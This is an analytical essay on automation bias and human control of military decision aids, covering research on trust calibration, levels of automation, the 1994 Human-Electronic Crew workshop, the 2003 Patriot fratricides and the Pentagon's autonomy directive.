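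A crew that needs ten seconds to check the aid's recommendation should do so in a quiet moment. In a dangerous one, it should accept the recommendation under ordinary conditions, but use the position it chose itself when the information on enemy positions is old. Crews that always check, or never do, will make the wrong choice in some of these cases.

A check can also miss the problem. If it detects only half of the exposed positions, its value in ordinary conditions falls from 10.5 points to 5.25, so the crew should spend only half as long on it. A check that relies on the same faulty sensor data that misled the aid may not justify any delay.

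No crew will do this arithmetic in flight, so the model's practical value depends on whether crews can learn to recognise the situations in the first column. Cohen and colleagues proposed teaching crews when an aid does well or badly and how to use the available time. They thought this would be more useful than teaching an aid's overall reliability or the details of its software.

A few years later, US Navy researchers St. John, Manes and Osga applied a similar idea to displays in *A "Trust But Verify" Design for Course of Action Displays*. They considered an officer who has to choose an aircraft to intercept an intruder. The computer compares the available aircraft's routes and fuel, and the officer makes the final choice. The researchers wanted the display to show when data was missing or unreliable, when conditions broke the computer's assumptions, and which factors the computer left out,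 such as a pilot's experience.

The design was also meant to let the officer check in more or less depth, either by glancing at the scores of several candidates or by opening the data behind them if something looked wrong. In the firing-position example, a quick glance is worthwhile at moments when a long check isn't. The design was preliminary and drew on interviews with four specialists, so it is a good argument for this kind of display rather than proof that it works.

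### Training with failures

A simple way to teach people that an aid can fail is to let it fail during training. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008). Twenty-four people learned to run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults, and some of them saw it give wrong diagnoses during practice. They later checked more of the information needed to verify its advice than the others did, but still less than they should have.

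In another of Skitka and Mosier's experiments, training that told people about automation bias had a more limited effect. It reduced errors of commission (following wrong advice) but not errors of omission (missing events the aid did not report). This seems reasonable, because a recommendation on the screen can remind a person to check it, while nothing prompts them to look for an event the aid has missed. Two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to make both kinds of error.

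Showing crews an aid's failures in training could also make them trust it too little. The students Dzindolet studied became too distrustful after seeing errors, so an instructor who shows only an aid's worst moments may teach crews to ignore it. Training would have to include a realistic share of successes, and failures that follow a pattern crews can learn.

### Explanations

Dzindolet and colleagues tried to restore their students' trust in the aid by explaining why it might make mistakes. Students who received the explanation relied on the aid more, even when its performance did not justify doing so. The explanation seems to have made the errors look excusable without helping the students recognise new ones.

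In *The Effects of Automated Decision Aid Reliability and Algorithm Modality*, Oduor also found that showing people how an aid reached its answers, in text or in a diagram, directly affected how much they said they trusted it. But, as in the Royal Navy's trial, an explanation is useful only if people read it and it helps them reject wrong answers.

### Showing confidence

Users can't tell from an overall reliability figure which answers to doubt. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested a possible solution in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006). Two groups of 15 instructor pilots flew simulated approaches with an aid that detected ice on the aircraft and advised them how to respond. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

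Pilots with the confidence display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy better. This is some of the best evidence for any of the remedies, because the participants were professionals and the experiment measured what happened to the aircraft as well as what the pilots thought. But in a later laboratory experiment with a different task, confidence displays changed neither trust nor performance, so the benefit may depend on the kind of decision.

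It also depends on whether the aid can detect when it is likely to be wrong. An aid may be able to report low confidence when a sensor is weak or two identities have similar scores. But in a situation its designers did not anticipate, it may report high confidence in an answer that is completely wrong.

The form of the advice matters too. In an earlier icing experiment with 27 pilots, Sarter and Beth Schroeder (2001) compared status displays, command displays and no aid. Accurate information from either display improved performance. Inaccurate information made pilots perform worse than those with no aid, especially with command displays. This supports the TADMUS designers' preference for status displays, although status displays can also mislead.

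### Making users accountable

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These students made fewer errors of both types. People seem to check more carefully when they expect to explain what they did.

Mosier and colleagues did not find the same effect when they tried to make airline pilots accountable. Pilots who already felt more responsible for their performance double-checked more often and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people. Professional pilots and warship captains are already accountable in their jobs, so a reminder from an experimenter may add very little.

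Accountability could even make automation bias worse in a headquarters or on a warship. A captain who wrongly overrules the aid has to explain why he ignored it, but he can blame the computer if he follows it and it is wrong. The students had no such incentive to follow the aid, because the experimenters wanted accurate decisions and had no interest in defending it. An armed force would get a similar benefit from accountability only if its inquiries treated accepting the aid's advice without good reason as seriously as rejecting it without good reason.

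### How far the results apply to officers

Dzindolet's participants and most of Skitka's were students with about an hour of practice. They had little at stake and no experience to judge the computer's advice by. A trained officer knows what a normal air picture looks like, and may notice an absurd label that a student would miss.

Experience does not seem to solve the problem. Airline pilots followed the false fire warning, and both pilots and dispatchers accepted poor routes from the flight-planning aid. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and found the same errors among novices and experts. The size of the effect in military use is harder to estimate from laboratory studies. Laboratory aids fail often, because an experimenter has only an hour or two to collect data, while a good military aid might go months without a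 serious failure. If steady reliability leads people to monitor an aid less closely, officers at sea may miss a larger share of failures than students do in a laboratory.

Real failures may also differ from those in the laboratory. St. John and colleagues pointed out that most laboratory studies make automation fail completely or unpredictably, so participants cannot learn when to be careful. Many real failures have a recognisable cause, such as bad weather affecting a sensor. That could give officers an advantage the students never had, if they are taught the causes. An enemy trying to deceive the aid would reduce that advantage.

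Recent experiments on AI advice have tested decisions closer to military ones, but often with civilian participants. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the bias levelled off among people who knew more. This suggests that a short introductory course could do harm by making officers less suspicious of AI without teaching them enough to recognise a bad answer.

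Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tested a more serious decision in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants in a simulated drone mission had to remember whether a target was an enemy or a civilian, and then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. Their first answers were right about 70 per cent of the time, but their accuracy fell to about 50 per cent after they heard the robot. They could not look at the evidence again, so the experiment shows how strongly advice can influence an uncertain person, but not whether an officer with a radar display would check the advice.

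The armed forces are still studying this problem with their own crews, as Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2026) did at the US Army's aeromedical laboratory in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*. Other researchers want to measure fighter pilots' trust continuously while they direct uncrewed aircraft, so that a display can adjust how much it explains as trust rises or falls. Such a display also needs an estimate of how reliable the aircraft's software is at that moment, because a doubtful pilot may need reassurance or may be right. Raeth and Reising had similarly hoped to use an estimate of trust to divide the work in the cockpit.

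## Who had the authority to act: approval, veto and automatic modes

The harm misplaced trust can do depends partly on what a system may do without human approval. An officer who believed a wrong label on the TADMUS display still had to give an order before anything happened, but a missile battery in automatic mode could fire on a wrong label unless somebody stopped it. Researchers call the share of a task that a machine does by itself the level of automation.

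### Levels of automation

The best-known scale comes from research on remote-controlled undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how operators and computers could share the control of such vehicles, especially their sensors and mechanical arms. In the wording that later researchers mostly use, the scale has ten steps:

1. The computer gives no help.
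2. It offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion, then carries it out.
7. It acts, then informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for that.
10. It decides and acts entirely by itself, whatever the person does.

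Up to step 5, the system acts only if a person agrees, but at step 6 it acts unless a person intervenes. The move from 5 to 6 therefore matters more than a reader might expect from the even numbering.

A single number for the level of automation also doesn't show which part of the work the machine does. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore divided a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers could set a different level for each. They were to judge the result first by its effects on the person's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill, and then by factors such as the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

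Rated roughly in this way, five military systems compare as follows. The numbers refer to the ten steps.

| System | Gathering | Analysing | Choosing an action | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TADMUS aid | High | Medium: labelled and ranked aircraft | Low: listed the actions that orders required (3) | None |
| DART | Low: planners loaded and corrected the data | High: simulated the whole movement | None: planners found the repair (1) | None |
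| Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, firing positions | High | High | Medium: recommended one (4) | None |
| Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, displays | High | High: inferred the crew's task | High (7) | High: rearranged the pages itself |
| Aegis | High | High | Low to high, depending on the mode | Low to high, depending on the mode |
| Patriot, semi-automatic | High | High | Medium: needed approval to fire (5) | High, once approved |
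| Patriot, automatic | High | High | High: fired unless stopped (6) | High |

Nearly all of these systems automated much of the information gathering and analysis, so even an officer who approved every action relied on the machine's picture of the situation. *Machine Failing* (2024) describes one reconstruction of the Vincennes incident as possible but unproven. In it, Aegis changed the airliner's track number without alerting the crew, and officers who asked about the old number received data on an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier.

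Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such models describe what operators of complex systems really do. They agree with Kaber that the results of automation depend on more than how people process information, and that researchers should study the problems designers face in real workplaces instead of artificial tasks. Their criticism applies to the table above, which shows what each machine could do but not whether the person in charge had the time or knowledge to stop it.

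### What each form of control demands

To approve an action, a person must know what the target is, whether the rules allow an attack and which friendly forces are nearby. To veto one, the person needs the same knowledge and must also notice that the countdown has started. The two modes differ most when the person runs out of time, because the system then acts under veto but not under approval.

Suppose ten tracks appear within a minute and the system proposes to fire at all of them. The crew needs 20 seconds to check each one and always reaches the right answer, so it can check only three in that minute.

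| | Crew must approve | Crew can veto |
|---|---|---|
| All ten are missiles | Fires at 3, and 7 get through | Fires at all 10 |
| All ten are friendly aircraft | Fires at none | Fires at 7 |

Which rule is safer depends on the situation. A commander has good reason to prefer the veto when expecting a mass missile attack, and to insist on approval when many friendly aircraft are nearby.

A third option is to authorise a class of actions in advance. The pilots of the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate did this when they set limits on the tasks it could take over, and a Patriot unit did it when it set the automatic mode for ballistic missiles. Someone has to consider beforehand which situations may arise and how reliably the system can distinguish them, which may take hours but takes no time once the fighting starts. However, the authorisation is only as reliable as the system's classification. If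 a battery may fire automatically at ballistic missiles and its computer mistakes an aircraft for one, the authorisation covers the aircraft too.

Finally, a person can switch a function off, but somebody first has to notice that it is misbehaving, know what else depends on it, and be ready to do the work by hand. John Hawley (2017), a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, wrote in *Patriot Wars* that people who have been supervising a machine are slower to detect a problem and to take back control. They may also lose the skills they need because they no longer practise them.

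### The 1994 workshop

Pilots, cockpit designers and AI specialists argued about these choices for four days in September 1994 at a workshop in Cambridge, "The Human-Electronic Crew: Can We Trust the Team?" It was the third in a series. The idea for the series became more urgent in 1987, when audiences in London and Swansea asked American speakers whether the pilot would always be in charge, and why they needed a pilot at all.

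According to Taylor and Reising, the organisers asked participants whether there were decisions that nobody should ever entrust to a pilot and computer working together. They also asked what oversight checks such a team needed and how it should communicate with higher authorities. Group Captain G. A. Miller of the British Ministry of Defence, who gave the keynote address, asked whether the human or the mission computer should lead.

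Miller called the question of who should have authority the easy issue and answered that the human should. Miller argued that computers could not match human ingenuity, including the ability to surprise an enemy with a move a computer might consider illogical. Miller wanted the computer to fly the aircraft while the human fought the battle.

Miller thought that how much to entrust to the machine depended on the consequences of a mistake. A computer could handle routine tasks alone if errors were tolerable, while life-threatening tasks needed both human and machine. There might be a range of predictable levels in between. As a Tornado squadron commander, Miller had let crews fly low through bad weather on terrain-following radar because the pilot could monitor and override it. Miller would not have trusted the electronics alone. Too much caution would also be a mistake, because a pilot who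 has to supervise everything gets no relief from the workload.

Better machines would not necessarily be given more authority to act. Miller pointed out that pilots sometimes had to identify a target by eye before attacking, partly because commanders doubted the sensors. But rules of engagement were also the politicians' last means of controlling events on the battlefield, and politicians would still want that control even if the sensors were perfect.

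The aircrew, who insisted on always being in charge, broadly agreed with Miller. They wanted information relevant to their own decision criteria, and did not want to become "tag along button pushers". CAMA, the German assistant for military crews, already had a similar limit and could not intervene with weapons unless the pilot ordered it to. At the other extreme, a paper by Seaman and Metzler raised the possibility of a totally automated battlefield.

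Saying that a person is "always in charge" settles who has the authority, but not whether that person can use it. The workshop paid less attention to this second problem. Its final list of 41 issues omits the questions about oversight checks and about which decisions should never be entrusted to a machine. The participants also gave low priority to keeping the human from "getting out of the loop". One group did see that advice from a poorly designed system could make pilots complacent, but it expected no major problem because everybody intended the pilot to be in control, although the Patriot crews of 2003 were formally in control too.

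### Whether an aid should think like its user

Participants also disagreed about how an electronic crew member should reason. Making it think like the pilot was one way to earn the pilot's trust, but the two might then make the same mistakes. Someone suggested solving each problem by two different methods, with some way of coordinating them. Researchers studying the Royal Navy's data fusion system had disagreed over much the same point.

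Suppose that a pilot and an aid each classify 90 per cent of aircraft correctly as friendly or hostile. If the aid follows the same reasoning as the pilot and makes all the same mistakes, both are wrong about 10 aircraft in 100, and no disagreement alerts the pilot. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong about only one aircraft in 100, but they disagree about 18, and the pilot has to work out which classification is right each time.

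A computer that reasons differently from the pilot is therefore the better protection if the pilot has time to settle disagreements. With only a few seconds, the pilot may simply pick one answer, and much of the advantage is lost. One discussion group mentioned a third option, a computer that communicates like a human but does not necessarily think like one. This seems the most promising of the three, since it could keep the independent check while making disagreements quicker to understand. However, the group admitted that there was no agreed model of human decision-making on which to build such a system.

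### Patriot's automatic mode

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once Safeguard's operators had permission to start, the computer controlled most of the battle. This was reasonable in a nuclear attack, when almost any risk was acceptable. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, where there were many more aircraft and a much greater chance of misidentifying one.

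Hawley took part in early studies that found the automatic mode unsuitable for use against aircraft, and when the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, its guidance was not to use that mode. The Army changed its position for ballistic missiles, using the automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. It came away very confident in the mode, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about known problems with having people supervise automation, but could not persuade the Army to be more cautious. The Army then used less experienced crews and trained them less.

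### Two aircraft in two weeks

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's transmissions, and displayed it as heading straight for the battery.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists several causes. The computer's criteria were very broad, covering anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado's transponder did not respond to the battery's coded query, probably because its power supply had failed without warning the aircrew. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler query. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so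 the battery crew had only a radio relay through another battery and a poor picture of the wider airspace.

The crew had about one minute to decide, and almost everything they knew about the target came from the computer. The inquiry found that they launched the missile themselves and followed the rules of engagement for self-defence. In its report, "autonomous" means that the battery was working apart from its battalion headquarters, not that the computer fired by itself.

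Commanders then told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. The commanders apparently wanted each target checked again before firing, and this seemed to be a way to restore human approval.

In early April, Patriot reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error investigators later attributed to radar interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare the launchers, and either did not know or forgot that the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor, searching for a missile with its own seeker, homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

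In a third incident, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the battery. Nobody was hurt. Sources disagree on the share of Patriot's engagements that went wrong because they count this incident differently. Hawley gives two out of 11, and *Machine Failing* gives three out of 12.

### Who or what was at fault

The Defense Science Board (2005) found that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks but not the 2003 Iraq war. In 30 days Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 sorties. Because there were so few enemy missiles, those two aircraft made up 18 per cent of the 11 targets it fired at. The board recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also blamed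 the coded transponder system, which had already performed badly in exercises, and the poor connections between Patriot and other air defences.

Giving crews more control would help only if they could use it. The British inquiry called the crew that shot down the Tornado fully trained, but said their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not concentrated on recognising false alarms. Hawley is harsher, arguing that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, and that the Army had prepared crews with rote drills when they needed practice with difficult cases. The Pentagon required "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined it, and in Hawley's experience having someone sit at the console was often enough to meet the requirement.

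Hawley also doubts that better training can solve the whole problem. Major General Michael Vane, who asked the laboratory for help after the shootdowns, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at staying alert for long periods when almost nothing happens.

*Machine Failing* puts more of the blame on the way the Army and its contractor, Raytheon, developed the software. They settled the requirements early and put off most testing with operators until the design was nearly complete, when changes were expensive. Operational tests had shown that Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or included it in training. According to the article, more experienced operators probably wouldn't have made much difference, since they would still have had little time or information to overrule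 the computer.

That is probably too pessimistic about the Tornado. The British inquiry concluded that if the Patriot crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. A crew that had practised with false alarms might have waited, though this would have been dangerous if the missile had been real. The F/A-18 case supports the article's argument better. The tactical director needed to prepare the launchers without authorising a shot, which was impossible in automatic mode. An Army board still recommended a reprimand for not stopping the engagement after launch, which Hawley considered unfair.

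*Machine Failing* contrasts this with the software the US Air Force used to schedule flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Air Force programmers had developed it in close contact with its users and repaired it during the operation, which flew out more than 120,000 people. This is a good argument for involving users early, but a scheduling error is much easier to correct than a mistaken missile launch.

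### The case for the automatic mode

A crew can't defend against ballistic missiles unaided. Suppose a radar detects a missile 60 kilometres away, flying at 1,500 metres a second. It will arrive in 40 seconds. If the interceptor has to launch at least 15 seconds before the missile arrives, the crew has 25 seconds to decide. If ten missiles arrive together, it has two and a half seconds for each. Nobody could calculate the intercepts by hand or usefully check ten identities in that time.

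Patriot performed well against missiles in 2003. The Defense Science Board reported that it engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight successes and one probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Despite his criticism, Hawley supports a high level of automation against mass missile attacks and warns that operators who trust the system too little can prevent it from working.

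The reaction to the second shootdown shows the danger of too much control. The Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without specific permission, even in self-defence. There is often too little time to get permission before a ballistic missile hits, so in Hawley's view the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles for it to intercept.

Still, nine engagements in 30 days fell far short of the mass attack that best justifies the automatic mode. The Army could have used more human control for most of the war and reserved the automatic mode for a heavy attack. Hawley's main complaint about the design was that it made such a compromise difficult, because the automatic mode was nearly all-or-nothing and gave operators few points at which to influence an engagement.

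The Army later gave Patriot crews more oversight of firing decisions and taught them to question the computer's classifications. But by 2017 it had not made their training much longer, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares Patriot with the Navy's Aegis as a case study in how an organisation's policies and procedures affect automation bias.

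### Recommending a target and selecting one

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, treats a weapon as autonomous if it can select and attack targets without further human action. Senior officials must normally approve new weapons of this kind before development and again before use. The directive makes an exception for supervised systems that defend bases, ships and the like against sudden or very heavy attacks, the task that best suits the automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis. All weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" leaves room for different kinds of weapon, but it could be as hard to enforce as "positive human control" was.

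Software that only recommends targets does not need this special review, because an officer still decides whether to attack. The best-known example is Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017. It uses AI to find possible targets in images and other sensor data, and later versions also help staffs match weapons to targets. NATO bought a version in 2025. When Maven only makes recommendations, it stays at about step 4 for choosing an action, but it automates much of the work of gathering and analysing information, as Patriot did even in semi-automatic mode.

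The officer's approval is therefore only as reliable as the check that precedes it. If one officer at a headquarters had to approve 80 proposed targets an hour, for instance, each would get 45 seconds, less than the Patriot crew had for the Tornado. But a headquarters can often slow down, since many of its targets will still be there an hour later. It can also require a second source for each identification, one that does not depend on the same software.
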